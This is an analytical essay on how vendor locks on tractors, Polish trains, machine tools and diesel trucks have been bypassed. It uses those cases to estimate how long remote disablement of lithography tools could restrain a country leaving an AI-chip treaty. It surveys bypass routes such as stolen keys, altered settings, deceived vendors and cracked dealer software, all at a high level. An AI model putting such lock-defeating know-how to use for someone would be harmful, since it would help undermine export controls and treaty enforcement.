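# Bypassing vendor software locks on tractors, machine tools and other industrial equipment, and what it suggests about lithography tools

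## What a vendor lock is and why its lifetime matters

A vendor lock is software or electronics that lets a manufacturer decide who may run or repair a machine, and where. Makers of tractors, trains and computer-controlled machine tools fit such locks, some to keep repair work within their own dealer networks and some to comply with export law. Locks have recently become a question in arms-control thinking too, because of lithography tools, the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon wafers (engineers also call them scanners). If a country left an international agreement limiting AI chips, the vendor of its lithography tools could respond by disabling them. Nobody has tested how long the tools would stay off, but people have defeated many locks on simpler equipment, and those cases are the closest evidence available.

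Such agreements exist so far only as proposals. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a full treaty in which the United States and China lead a coalition that caps the computation used to train AI systems and gathers AI chips into monitored buildings. Their draft treats chipmaking equipment, including lithography tools, more strictly than chips. A chip is useful for a few years, but a plant can make chips for many, and they worry that a country could join, build up its own chip supply chain and then withdraw. Chip sales between members are therefore presumed approved, while equipment sales need the consensus of the governing council. The tools are also convenient to control because so few firms make them. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of tools that use extreme ultraviolet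 light (EUV), which the most advanced chips require; older tools use deep ultraviolet light (DUV). Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that nobody could at present build a secret plant for frontier AI chips, so a departing country would depend heavily on the tools it already had. The draft treaty requires that country to give twelve months' notice and, within that time, to surrender its advanced chipmaking equipment or make it permanently inoperable.

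A country leaving to build forbidden AI has little reason to comply with that last clause. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists shared export controls among the available measures but says they are hard to make robust against a member that later decides to break the agreement. Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten proposed in a Dutch newspaper that ASML sell its most advanced scanners only to organisations that meet democratic and safety conditions. Van Gerven (2026) replied in *You can't address AI's risks by banning ASML's exports* that only international agreements can address those risks. Disabling tools from outside would stop those already in the departing country's factory for as long as the lock held, which neither restricting sales nor signing a treaty would do.

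### How each kind of lock works

Most modern locks depend on firmware, the software stored in a machine's own controllers. NIST's *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018) defines firmware as software that gives low-level control of a device's hardware and is stored in memory that keeps its contents when the power is off. To sign firmware, the vendor uses a private key, which is a long secret number, to calculate a signature from the finished file, then attaches the signature to the file. The machine holds a matching public key, which can confirm a signature but cannot produce one. When somebody loads new firmware, the controller checks that the file, the signature and the public key agree. If even one character of the file has changed, the check fails, and the controller discards the file and keeps the old version, or halts at start-up. The private key never has to leave the vendor's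 premises. The machine only has to protect its public key from replacement, because anyone who could substitute another key could sign firmware for that machine.

Signing began as a defence against intruders, and it still is one. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), written for NIST, the US standards agency, describes mechanisms that protect a computer against unauthorised changes, detect the changes that get through and help it recover. Whether signing also locks out the owner depends on who authorises changes. TechTarget's *How can platform firmware be protected from attacks* distinguishes the manufacturer's authentication of an update from the owner's authorisation to install it. An owner who wants to install something the manufacturer has not signed can authorise the installation but cannot supply the manufacturer's authentication.

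Dealer authentication is a check that lets only the vendor's approved technicians use certain repair functions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, and five states gave a detailed public description of one such system in their lawsuit against the tractor maker Deere. According to the FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2025), a large tractor can carry more than 20 electronic controllers, and some repairs to them need Deere's full repair program, which Deere licenses only to its dealers. The dealer's technician connects the program to the tractor, reads the error codes, downloads a customised file of controller software from a Deere server and installs it. A replacement controller needs such a file before the repair is complete, and so do some replacement sensors and valves. Because the file is on Deere's server and not in the tractor, a farmer without a dealer's licence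 can install a working new part and still have a broken machine. Dealers can install the file through the program but can't modify it or read its source code.

Those are a plaintiff's allegations, and no court ruled on them before the parties settled in July 2026. *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2026) explains that the settlement requires Deere to give owners and independent repairers tools equivalent to the dealers', with the last functions due by December 31, 2026.

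An activation key is a code without which a machine, or one of its functions, will not start. Vendors often build the hardware for a paid option into every machine, so a customer who buys the option later receives only a code. The vendor typically computes the code from the machine's serial number and a secret, and the controller checks it. If the controller verifies a signature, the secret stays with the vendor, as it does with firmware. In weaker designs, the controller computes the expected code itself and compares the two, so every machine sold contains a copy of the secret. If the key is missing or wrong, either only that option or the whole machine stays off. Keys can also expire, like other time-limited licences. Deere, for example, sells owners its limited repair program a year at a time, at $3,160 for the first year and $2,560 for each renewal, according to the FTC.

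A relocation detector combines an activation key with a sensor that detects when a machine has been moved. The machine-tool builder Mazak began fitting these detectors to its computer-controlled metal-cutting machines to stop owners reselling them to buyers excluded by export law. According to American Machinist's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility and Export Compliance*, any move trips the detector, and the machine will not restart until the owner obtains a new code from Mazak. Techdirt's *Latest Twist On DRM Of Physical Products* relays one owner's account of a Mori Seiki milling machine that uses both satellite positioning and a gyroscope. In all these designs, the electronics establish only that the machine has moved. The vendor's staff decide whether the new location is acceptable and can question the owner before issuing a code, so the lock's effectiveness depends on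 their ability to recognize false answers.

Remote disablement means stopping a machine from a distance. A vendor can do this by sending a command, sending an update or withholding permission. A stop command arrives over a network, and the machine halts after checking a signature or shared secret to confirm that the command came from the vendor. An update installs new firmware that stops the machine. With both commands and updates, the vendor holds the secret, and the machine keeps running if the message fails the check or if the machine has no connection to the vendor.

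Withheld permission works the opposite way. The machine needs a fresh licence at intervals, checks its signature and date, and stops when the old licence lapses, so cutting the connection makes it stop sooner. Scher and colleagues discuss both designs for AI chips: kill switches that would let the United States and China shut off each other's chip clusters, and hardware locks that need continuing approval from several parties. A country planning its exit would need to know which design a lithography tool uses. ASML has told officials that it can disable its machines in Taiwan remotely, according to unnamed people cited by the Taipei Times (2024), but that ability could rest on any of the three mechanisms.

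All the checks so far run as software, which a person with enough control over the machine can change. A hardware root of trust puts the first check in a protected chip that is hard to alter or replace. In a data-centre computer, according to Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow’s Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency*, the chip confirms the digital signature on the first piece of firmware before that piece runs. Each later piece is also checked before it runs, up to the core of the operating system. The key used to check signatures, or a fingerprint of it, is commonly stored in memory that the manufacturer can write only once. If a signature does not match, the computer either does not start or starts from a stored copy known to be good.

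Such a chip strengthens the other locks, but they can still be bypassed. A flaw in any piece of signed software can let unauthorized code run despite the checks, and a thief who has the vendor's signing key can sign their own code without needing a flaw. The chip also protects only the controllers that depend on it to start up. Industrial machines contain many controllers of different ages and from different suppliers, and it would be unusual for all of them to have the same protection.

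### Ways around a lock

A bypass is any way of making a locked machine work without the vendor's informed permission. An insider or a thief can supply the vendor's own key or service program, so that every check passes normally. The software can be altered to remove the check or the consequences of failing it, with the hardware left as it was. It is also possible to tamper with the chips and wiring that the check depends on, or to replace the locked electronics with a new controller that runs the machine's existing motors and sensors. Finally, an owner can deceive the vendor into granting permission.

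These routes differ in how many machines they unlock and how much work remains afterwards. A stolen key that fits a whole product line unlocks every machine in it. A false statement to the vendor's service desk unlocks one machine and may not work a second time. An owner who replaces the controller has to write or find all the control software that the old one contained. That may be a modest task for a simple machine, but the control software is a large part of what the customer paid for in a lithography tool.

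### Four achievements that reports confuse

News reports often say that somebody "hacked" or "unlocked" a machine, which can mean at least four different things. The most limited is a first bypass, in which one locked machine or function works once without permission, often on a workbench. A repeatable bypass is a procedure that other people can use on other machines of the same type with the same result.

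Security evaluators have long scored the first attack on a device separately from its repetition on others. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a guidance document for the European Union's certification scheme, tells laboratories to score an attack in two parts. "Identification" covers devising the attack and showing that it works. "Exploitation" covers a different attacker repeating it on another device from written instructions. More points mean a harder attack, and more than a month of work counts five points in identification but eight in exploitation. Work that has to be repeated for every device protects better than work done once. If the first attack exposes a master key shared by all the devices, exploitation scores no points.

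The scoring assumes that the first attacker passes everything on to the second. ENISA treats that as a worst case, since competing criminals may keep their discoveries to themselves, but several laboratories working under one government probably would share theirs. However, the comparison with smart cards makes attacking a lithography tool look easier than it is, because an attacker can ruin any number of cards while learning, while a country with a few dozen lithography tools would hesitate to risk even one.

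Production is restored when the machine again makes usable products. With a tractor, this happens within minutes of the bypass. A lithography tool that powers up and responds to its operators may still be far from that point, because it has to align each pattern with the previous one to within a few nanometres, and engineers must recover that accuracy through calibration and test wafers. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites an OECD count of more than a thousand process steps for some chips and notes that a plant needs complete, qualified production lines. Unlocking the lithography tool therefore won't restore chip production if an outage has idled the other machines on the line or if their vendors have also withdrawn.

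The hardest of the four is sustaining production without the vendor. Lithography tools need planned maintenance, spare parts and occasionally a specialist. ASML's *Our business strategy* describes a layered service organisation in which first-line engineers pass difficult faults to colleagues who specialise in particular modules. ASML says about 95% of problems are solved locally and the rest go to a regional network. A country that has broken with ASML would lose the local experts too, because they work for ASML. Governments have noticed that they can apply pressure by restricting service alone. In 2024 the US administration was reportedly pressing the Netherlands to make companies stop servicing sensitive chipmaking equipment in China that they had sold before Dutch export controls took effect (Fortune, 2024). Such an order involves no lock, so the machines would run until something wore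 out.

### Lock lifetime and restoration time

These distinctions give us two measures of time. Lock lifetime is the time from the start of serious work on a lock to the first working bypass. Restoration time is the time from shutdown until the machine again makes usable products. The two can start at different times, because work on a lock doesn't have to begin on the day of the shutdown. They also end at different points, since lock lifetime ends with the least of the four achievements and restoration time with the third.

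A hypothetical case shows how much lock lifetime and restoration time can differ. A vendor disables a country's scanners on January 1. Engineers start work on the lock that day and have one scanner under their control on April 1, so the lock lifetime is three months. They then need until June to make the procedure safe for the other machines, and until October 1 to recover the calibration and print wafers that pass inspection, so the restoration time is nine months. Now suppose the same country had foreseen the shutdown, had set engineers to work on a spare scanner a year before, and had succeeded after eleven months. The lock lifetime would be eleven months, but after the shutdown the country would need only two weeks to apply what it had learned and six more to recalibrate. It would be making chips again by about March 1, a much shorter outage despite the longer lock lifetime.

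Such preparation is useful only if the vendor has not changed the lock in the meantime, and a vendor that expects trouble can change it. Still, a twelve-month notice period for withdrawal gives the departing country a year to prepare, and a government that meant to keep its tools would be unlikely to wait for the notice period to begin. A long lock lifetime is therefore weak evidence for a long outage unless one also knows when the work started, which is the date published accounts most often leave out.

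How long an outage needs to last depends on what the remaining parties need the time for. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends only four months' notice of withdrawal, roughly how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken, because the signatories need time to stay ahead of a rival that has begun to build. By that standard, a nine-month outage would be useful, but a two-month outage would be of little use. Shutting down the tools would stop additions to the country's stock of chips, but the chips already there would keep working. Only an outage of several years, about the useful life of a chip, would wear the stock down.

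## Security researchers who unlocked tractors and trains

Whether an outage lasts months or years depends partly on how fast a skilled team can defeat a lock. Security researchers have described two attempts in enough detail to estimate how long each took. In one, a researcher who goes by the name Sick Codes took over the touchscreen computers in John Deere tractors. In the other, three members of a Polish hacking team restarted passenger trains that would not move after an independent workshop had serviced them.

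### Sick Codes and the Deere displays

In August 2021, Sick Codes and several other researchers spoke at DEF CON, a hacking convention in Las Vegas, about flaws in the systems of Deere and other agricultural companies. Press accounts differ on the type of flaw. Fierce Sensors' *Sick Codes jailbreaks tractor at DefCon in right-to-repair move* describes flaws in the programming interfaces that tractor software uses to exchange data, while the trade magazine Precision Farming Dealer mentions bugs in an operating system. Sick Codes said the flaws endangered the food supply because an intruder who controlled a sprayer could ruin a field with too much pesticide. Deere replied that the claimed exploits gave nobody access to customer accounts, dealer accounts or sensitive personal information, but it and other manufacturers fixed some of the flaws.

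Some farmers were unhappy about the fixes, and one emailed Sick Codes to complain that he was spoiling their equipment, according to Jalopnik's *New Jailbreak Code For John Deere Is Here To "Liberate The Tractors"*. TechRadar's *Even John Deere tractors aren't safe from jailbreaking and hacker attacks* reports that Deere's response stopped people from customising or fixing their own machines. Owners may rely on the same security hole that an intruder could use, so an update that closes it shuts out both. Sick Codes then set out to show farmers that they could get root access, which is full control over a computer's operating system, on the machines they owned.

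He demonstrated it at the next DEF CON, on August 13, 2022, on two displays that Deere fits to many of its tractors, the 2630 and the 4240. He had first used a weakness in the display's restart check to make it treat him as a certified dealer. That gave him more than 1.5 gigabytes of logs meant for authorised technicians, and the logs helped him find a second weakness. He had to attach small processors to the display's circuit board to exploit it, but doing so gave him root access. To prove it, he ran a farm-themed version of the 1990s shooting game *Doom* on the tractor's screen.

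Sick Codes said the final attack took two minutes. According to The Autopian, developing it took months of trial and error on several displays. ENISA's scoring of smart-card attacks likewise separates the effort of devising an attack from that of repeating it. He did not publish when he started, but if farmers' complaints about the 2021 talk prompted the work, as he said, it took no more than the twelve months between the two conventions. His earlier experience with Deere's systems must have saved him some time.

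Nearly everything published about the method comes from one interview he gave to *Wired*, so the many articles don't independently confirm it. But Deere did not dispute the result, though it had strong reason to. Deere said in a statement that he had obtained the capabilities through "invasive/persistent physical access", by taking a product apart and by reverse engineering its software, and that he had put no customer's or dealer's equipment, networks or data at risk.

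Deere added that any researcher with unfettered physical access and enough time will eventually be able to "adversely impact the operations of a device", whoever makes it. The company meant to reassure farmers who feared an attack over the internet. A country with a disabled lithography tool in its own factory has the same physical access, but Deere's statement doesn't show that the country could get the tool working, because interfering with a machine is much easier than making it do its job.

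Deere could not easily close the second hole. Sick Codes doubted that it could patch the flaws completely without full disk encryption, which scrambles a computer's stored data so that nobody can read or alter it without a key. The Autopian reported that this would require a significant overhaul in new designs and would probably never reach tractors already in use. An update can correct a programming error in a display that is already on a farm, but it cannot add a protected chip to hold an encryption key. Day (2022), in *Hacker Gains Access To Tractor Diagnostics With New John Deere Jailbreak*, also expected Deere to close the holes in future hardware. The strength of a lock is therefore largely fixed when the machine is built, so an estimate of how long a particular lock would last should consider the machine's age before the vendor's current security.

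### What control of a display gives

Sick Codes's jailbreak gave him root access to the tractor display, so he could read and change any file on it, see the diagnostic logs and run his own programs. The logs are useful to farmers because they can show what is wrong with a tractor without a visit from a dealer. Precision Farming Dealer wrote that the jailbreak let him take control of several tractor models through their displays, which goes further than what he showed.

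However, the display is only one of the tractor's many computers. Root access to it does not provide the customised file from Deere's server that some repairs need, or a signature that the engine controller would accept, if that controller checks for one. The coverage of the talk does not describe anyone using an altered display to command the engine, transmission or hydraulic controllers. An attacker could still use the display to attack other controllers, because it exchanges messages with the rest of the machine, but each controller would take separate work. Popular Science's *John Deere tractors are getting the jailbreak treatment from hackers* mentions the possibility of chaining such weaknesses to other attacks.

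Sick Codes jailbroke one tractor component, which is the first of the four achievements that reports tend to confuse. He thought somebody could use his findings to build a tool that made the jailbreak easier, which would have been the second. His jailbreak would not have restarted a tractor that had stopped because it needed a file from a dealer.

### How the Polish trains came to a stop

The train case went much further, and both sides have published accounts of it. BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023) summarises a talk the team gave in December 2023. The manufacturer, Newag, set out its own version, with a detailed timeline, in *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* ("Is the Polish railway safe?", 2025). The accounts contradict each other about the cause but agree on much of what happened.

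In 2017 Newag delivered eleven Impuls electric trains to Koleje Dolnośląskie, the regional operator in Lower Silesia. Each train needed a thorough overhaul after a million kilometres. An independent workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), won the contract for about $5.5 million; Newag had bid about $750,000 more. The contract, signed on September 7, 2021, allowed 60 working days per train. SPS took the first train apart, sent the components out for checking and reassembled it according to the manufacturer's roughly 20,000-page manual. The on-board computer showed the train as ready to run, but no power reached the motors. A second train did the same. SPS then brought in a working train, partly to tow one of the others, but it stopped too when staff coupled it to a stationary train. At the time of the talk, nobody had established why.

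On April 14, 2022 the operator asked Newag for help with one of the trains, and on April 22 SPS wrote about another. BadCyber says that Newag refused to help. Newag says that it offered to examine a train at its factory in Nowy Sącz, but that SPS would not send it because SPS had asked for a court-appointed expert to inspect the trains first. On May 26 Newag told SPS that somebody had interfered with the train's software and safety systems. The next day SPS denied this and reported the same fault on two more trains. On June 2 the operator reported faults on another two, which had not yet gone for overhaul. According to iFixit's *Polish Train Maker Is Suing the Hackers Who Exposed Its Anti-Repair Tricks*, team member Michał Kowalczyk thought these two made Newag's explanation look suspicious, because SPS could hardly have damaged trains it had never touched.

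Meanwhile, contractual penalties were costing SPS more than $1,000 for each day a train stood in the workshop. Someone at SPS searched online for "Polish hackers" and found Dragon Sector, a team known for its success in hacking competitions. Kowalczyk and Sergiusz Bazański, who had worked on the security of Toshiba laptops, took the job. Jakub Stępniewicz, who had experience in industrial automation, joined them.

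BadCyber gives durations but no dates, and Newag's calendar does not record the hiring. Together they allow a reasonable guess at the timing. According to BadCyber, SPS hired the team after the press had noticed that six of the operator's longest trains were out of service. Newag's calendar first lists a fourth, fifth and sixth affected train between May 27 and June 2, 2022. If the six trains in both accounts are the same, SPS hired the team in June at the earliest, and the first train restarted no earlier than late July. The restart cannot have been much later than autumn, because the national competition office had a report listing the GPS locations in the lock by the end of the year.

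### Seven or eight weeks of work

The team had a train that would not move, two spare on-board computers and a development kit from the computer's manufacturer. The team had no documentation for the computer, and the kit could load software onto it but not read the software already there. An experiment with an older version of the software left one spare computer unresponsive. The team eventually found a way to copy the memory, but the analysis software for that type of processor was poor, so they had to improve it before they could understand the program.

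After a month and a half, SPS told the team that the operator could wait no longer and intended to end the contract in a week. By then the team had copied the memory of several on-board computers, some from working trains and others from trains that should have run but didn't. Almost every train had a different version of the software, which made comparison slow. Even so, the team found stored values that differed between the running and stationary trains. They could test their guesses at a desk, because a computer removed from its train worked for a while before it detected that the rest of the train was missing.

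With less than a day left, the researchers had a combination that looked right. Then the last working spare computer burned out, and they had to build a working one from two damaged ones. It was ready at two in the morning, and one researcher took it to the workshop on a train that ran late. The first attempt failed because they had overlooked one value. The train started at 8:42, and at 9:30 the operator's delegation arrived, saw it and kept the contract.

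The lock therefore lasted about seven and a half weeks. *Polish hackers repair trains deliberately blocked by manufacturer*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), rounds this to two months. The first bypass took about five person-months if all three researchers worked full time, which is unclear from the accounts.

Much of this time went on problems that the owner of a disabled lithography tool would not have. SPS did not know that there was a lock, and the team spent weeks learning to read a computer for which it had no documentation. A country whose scanners had just stopped on a vendor's command would know at once to look for a lock, and could have studied the computers beforehand. But the team was able to find the answer by comparing stationary trains with running ones of the same type. If a vendor disabled every scanner in a country on the same day, engineers would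 have no running machine to compare with, unless they had copied the memory of one in advance.

### The conditions in the software

After restarting the trains, the team spent months more investigating why they had stopped. In total it analysed the software of 29 trains from several operators. In 24 of them it found functions that were missing from the official instructions.

Kowalczyk told iFixit that the earliest version of the main lock counted the days a train stood unused and locked it after ten. An overhaul takes much longer than that, but so can an ordinary wait for one, which would explain why the two trains failed before they reached SPS. Newag repaired those two without saying what it had done. When Dragon Sector examined them afterwards, the limit had become 21 days. Newer software also locked a train if it stood for a set period, ten days according to BadCyber, inside one of several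 areas on the map. The areas covered the workshops of companies that compete with Newag for repair work, and one covered a Newag site, with an extra condition that the team took to be for testing. The location test was crude enough that, according to iFixit, one batch of trains switched off while passing through the station at Mińsk Mazowiecki, where a competing workshop is based, and left passengers stranded.

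The team also reported a lock that took effect when somebody replaced a particular component, and another that took effect at a million kilometres, when the overhaul is due. One train had a faulty date condition. Its computer reported a broken compressor if the day of the month was at least 21, the month at least November and the year at least 2021. The operator had scheduled the train for servicing in November 2021, but it went in early and came back in January 2022, when the condition no longer held. It failed on November 21, 2022, a year late. Because the program tests the day and month separately, the train recovers by itself on December 1 and fails again on December 21.

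Some trains had an undocumented way for staff to release the lock from the driver's cab. After the press reported the first restart, the trains received a software update that removed this option. That update, and probably the change from ten days to 21, altered the lock while others were working on it. In one train, the team also found a device that received the lock's status from the on-board computer and was connected to a mobile-phone modem. A country that expected its lithography tools to be shut down would have a reason to refuse updates, but it might then have to go without the vendor's improvements and support while it waited.

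### Unlocking the rest of the fleet

Word spread, and operators in other cities turned out to have trains with the same problem. The team built a tool that cleared the locks, and BadCyber reports that it worked on all of them. Dragon Sector therefore had a repeatable bypass and returned trains to use, the second and third of the four achievements. Newag concedes that the intervention let SPS start the trains and complete the overhauls, and this concession is credible because Newag is hostile to the team.

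Dragon Sector left the lock in place on at least one train, which went on failing twice a year. Woźniak explains in *Newag admits* that the on-board computer keeps its program in one kind of memory and its settings in another. The team changed only the settings, because a train with a changed program would have needed full recertification before it could legally run on public tracks. In the train with the date condition, the lock was in the program itself. A government restarting its own scanners would not face this legal obstacle, but the case shows that unlocking the other trains depended heavily on where the programmer had stored the lock's state. The operator Koleje Mazowieckie got round the location condition more simply, by cutting off the position signal.

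The trains remain vulnerable on the fourth achievement, independence from the vendor. iFixit later reported that three more trains had locked, and that Newag at first refused to unlock them but then relented. Kowalczyk told iFixit that Newag had previously charged about €25,000 per unlocking.

### Newag's denial and the courts

Newag denies that it introduced anything meant to cause failures or keep competitors from servicing its trains. It argues that it would have no motive, since maintenance is only about 5% of its business and breakdowns harm its reputation with buyers. It says that SPS took on the work without the necessary software or licence, never asked for either, and then paid hackers to break in, and that this interference could have caused all kinds of faults. Newag reported the matter to Poland's internal security and military counterintelligence services. 404 Media's *Polish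 Hackers Repaired Trains the Manufacturer Artificially Bricked* reported that the company also demanded that operators take the repaired trains out of service.

Most of the evidence suggests that Newag wrote the locking code. The same functions appeared in trains belonging to different operators, some of which had no dealings with SPS. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency response team, judged the team's analysis trustworthy, according to Woźniak, and Rollingstock World reported that a former digital minister, Janusz Cieszyński, had confirmed the findings. A director of Koleje Mazowieckie told a parliamentary meeting that his company ran 23 types of vehicle and had seen the problem only in the Newag trains. Newag once suggested that the hackers might have introduced the locks themselves, but it states in its own lawsuit that they installed no modified software. No court has ruled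 on who wrote the code. Its authorship does not affect the lock lifetime, because the team needed seven or eight weeks either way.

Officials have moved slowly. SPS complained to the competition office on July 28, 2022. Newag says the office declined to open a case that year and treated the matter as a civil dispute. The office started an investigation after the story became public in December 2023, according to Gizmodo's *How a Group of Train Hackers Exposed a Right-to-Repair Nightmare*.

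Newag sued SPS and the three researchers in Warsaw for copyright infringement and unfair competition, and in Gdańsk for unfair competition and infringement of personal rights. iFixit puts the claims at 6.45 million and 5.1 million złoty, together more than $3 million. Krechetov and Savenkova (2024) reported in *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* that SPS was preparing a counterclaim for an apology and the cost of the idle trains.

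The Warsaw case opened on August 28, 2024, and the judge refused Newag's request to hold it in private. Much of it concerns a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union that lets a lawful purchaser decompile a program (turn it back into readable code) to correct errors. Newag argues that the team only altered a stored value, which corrected no error and therefore didn't require decompiling anything. Woźniak replies that nobody could have known which value to alter without first understanding the program. Newag (2026), the company's accounts for 2025, mentions three court cases decided that year, all with other parties. This is weak evidence that both suits were still open at the end of 2025, and no ruling in either appears to have followed since.

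### The demonstrations compared

| | Deere systems, 2021 | Deere displays, 2022 | Newag trains, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Sick Codes and several others | Sick Codes | Three members of Dragon Sector |
| Time to first bypass | Not published | Months, probably under a year | About seven and a half weeks |
| Access | Programming interfaces and an operating system | Several displays, opened up, with work on the circuit board | Stationary and running trains, two spare computers, a development kit |
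| Class of weakness | Programming errors | A restart check that accepted a false dealer; weak protection against physical tampering | Lock state held in settings that could be changed without the vendor |
| Result | Manufacturers fixed some flaws | Root access to the display and its logs | Trains back in use at several operators; at least one left locked |

In both timed cases, a very small team with ordinary equipment defeated the lock within a year. Neither team had the vendor's secrets or an insider's help. A large company had built each machine, and Deere employed more than 300 people in product and information security. A government could hire many such teams and buy them better equipment. However, the table is not a sound basis for estimating how long a lock typically lasts.

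### Failures that nobody publishes

Conferences invite speakers who have succeeded. A researcher who spends half a year on a machine without unlocking it has little to present and usually moves on. Suppose twenty teams each attack a different lock, five succeed after about two months, and the other fifteen give up after six. Anyone who followed the conference programmes would know only of the five locks that lasted about two months. The other fifteen lasted longer than six months, and nobody knows how much longer.

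The Polish case nearly became one of the unpublished failures. The train started 48 minutes before the delegation arrived. If it hadn't started by then, the operator would probably have ended the contract. The team might have lost its access to the trains, and there might have been no talk, even though the software would have had the same weaknesses.

Researchers also choose their targets. Sick Codes picked displays that are common on farms because they were easy to find and many people would care about the result. He told ABC News in Australia that Deere led its industry in security and that nobody had looked at some of the other manufacturers. If he was right, his target was not unusually easy to break into by the standards of farm machinery. But farm machinery as a whole may be easier to break into than products such as game consoles, whose makers have spent years trying to stop their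 own customers from bypassing the locks. Dragon Sector did not choose its target. SPS brought it a broken train, and the team was sceptical at first. The train case is therefore better evidence of how an arbitrary lock would hold up, although the public heard of it only because the team succeeded.

Some successes stay hidden too, which biases the estimate in the opposite direction. People who sell pirated dealer software have a commercial reason to keep their methods secret, and intelligence services do not publish theirs. Companies also commission attacks and keep the findings private. In July 2022 Deere had 20 college students try to hack one of its tractors, and its security officer said the purpose was to find holes so that the company could close them. If hidden successes are common, locks fail more often than the public record suggests, though we can infer little from this about how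 long each success took.

Lawsuits further limit what is publicly known about this work. The Dragon Sector researchers gave a talk under their own names, and Newag is now suing them personally for a share of more than $3 million. In its account of the affair, the company says the hackers made the civil claims easier to prepare by publishing their names and identifying their client. Others who unlock industrial machines for a living will have noticed, and some may choose not to describe their work publicly.

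## Cracked farm software and the right-to-repair record

Sellers of bypasses have to find customers, so outsiders can learn about the trade even when the sellers keep their methods secret. Koebler (2017) described the trade in cracked Deere software in *Why American Farmers Are Hacking Their Tractors With Ukrainian Firmware*, an article for the technology site Motherboard. According to his sources, programmers in Poland, Ukraine and other Eastern European countries cracked the software, and American farmers and mechanics got it through invitation-only forums. Koebler joined one forum by buying a $25 dummy diagnostic part and found dozens of threads from farmers who wanted to fix or modify their tractors.

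The most useful item was a copy of the repair program that Deere's technicians use. Someone familiar with it told Koebler that it could calibrate injectors and turbochargers and load new software into a tractor's controllers. Traders also offered, in some cases for free, the controller files, the drivers and copied cables that connect a laptop to the tractor, programs that change the speed limit, and generators that produce licence keys without Deere's involvement.

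TechPowerUp's *Jailbreaking American Tractors with Ukrainian Firmware* (2017), published the same month as Koebler's article, listed a key generator at $99, a program for unscrambling controller files at $499 and a cable at about $80, or $678 for all three. Kevin Kenney, a Nebraska farmer who campaigns for repair laws, told Koebler that Deere charged $230 plus $130 an hour to send a technician to authorise a replacement part. A farmer who avoided two such visits would have recovered the $678. The software and cable figures are asking prices from a single article, but even if the true prices were several times higher, they would be small next to the cost of a modern tractor.

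The cracked software could complete a repair, unlike Sick Codes's later jailbreak of a display. Kenney said an independent mechanic can fit a new transmission, but the tractor can't drive out of the shop until somebody authorises the part. Another Nebraskan, who repaired machines with cracked software, said a customer's nearest dealership might be 40 miles away and his own shop one mile. With a working copy of the dealer program, he could do what the dealer would have done.

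Much of this trade involved getting past a licence check on a laptop rather than the checks inside the tractor. A reverse engineer on the forum told Koebler that the programs were usually the manufacturer's own, which anybody could obtain but which needed a licence. Once a seller had got past the licence check, the tractor could not distinguish the mechanic from a dealer. Deere has to put its repair program on laptops at dealerships across the country, and a single leaked copy is enough for sellers to work from. The key generators point to a second weakness, because a working one usually means that the vendor did not sign its keys.

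A copied program is less useful when the repair also needs a customised file from Deere's server. The traders' stock of controller files would help only if one tractor's file worked in another. With a lithography tool, much would similarly depend on how much of the service software the vendor's engineers bring into the factory rather than keep on the vendor's computers.

### What a market adds to a demonstration

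A conference demonstration shows that an expert defeated a lock at least once. When strangers pay for a bypass, install it themselves and return to the forum with questions, it probably works on many machines and for unskilled users. In ENISA's scoring, almost all the effort then goes into identifying the attack, and exploiting it takes almost none.

The market evidence also has gaps. Koebler did not report testing the programs or counting their users, and several of the people he quoted wanted legislators to pass repair laws. Nobody reported when the crackers had started work on a given program, so the evidence does not show how long a lock lasts. The trade also needs many identical machines, because sellers recover the cost of the first bypass from many buyers. Lithography tools don't have that many buyers, so a government would have to pay for the first bypass itself and then use it on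 a few dozen machines. It could afford to, but it would not have thousands of users trying the software on different models and reporting what fails.

### Emissions controls on diesel trucks

The largest documented market is for products that defeat emissions controls on diesel vehicles. These controls are only partly vendor locks. Manufacturers install them because the Clean Air Act, the main US air pollution law, requires it, and most of the time the equipment just cleans the exhaust. But the engine's software also monitors the equipment, and on many vehicles it cuts the engine's power if the driver lets the exhaust-cleaning fluid run out. Some owners resent the cost of upkeep or want more power or better mileage, so they buy software that reprograms the engine's computer to run without the equipment and without showing a warning light. Similarly, a government would want a shutdown lock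 on a lithography tool, but the tool's owner would not.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has counted some of these vehicles. EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) covers heavy pickups, of 8,500 to 14,000 pounds, whose owners had the controls completely removed or disabled between 2009 and 2019. The agency's analysts worked from the sales records of 26 companies. They counted each copy of the software as one truck, because sellers typically tie a copy to a single vehicle. (People who defeat manufacturers' locks evidently find locks useful for protecting their own sales.)

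Some of the records came from the software's makers and others only from distributors. When only a distributor's records were available, the analysts assumed that it accounted for 25, 50 or 75 percent of a product's sales, depending on how many other shops offered it, and scaled the number up. The records alone gave 352,109 trucks. Scaling raised the total to 557,478, about 15 percent of the comparable diesel pickups of model year 2003 or later. More than a third of that total depends on rough assumptions about distributors.

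| Model years | Main controls removed | Trucks in sales records | With EPA's scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2006 | Exhaust recirculation, oxidation catalyst | 57,246 | 72,904 |
| 2008–2010 | The same, plus a soot filter | 100,246 | 129,555 |
| 2007–2012 | The same, plus a nitrogen-oxide trap | 78,142 | 150,954 |
| 2010 onwards | Soot filter and a catalyst that needs exhaust fluid | 116,478 | 204,066 |

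EPA said it was not estimating how common tampering is nationally. Its count is more likely too low than too high for the trucks it covers. The agency had no sales data for 12 of the 57 product lines it knew of, and it left out trucks with altered software but intact equipment. However, some buyers may never have installed what they bought. A speaker on a podcast published by EPA (2023) said that no one really knows the extent of the problem and that as many as 40 percent of all diesel trucks could be affected.

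Manufacturers added equipment and software with each generation of controls, and sellers defeated them every time. The 45 product lines with data came from 28 companies and unlocked an average of about 12,400 trucks each. With that many customers, a small firm can pay for a lot of engineering.
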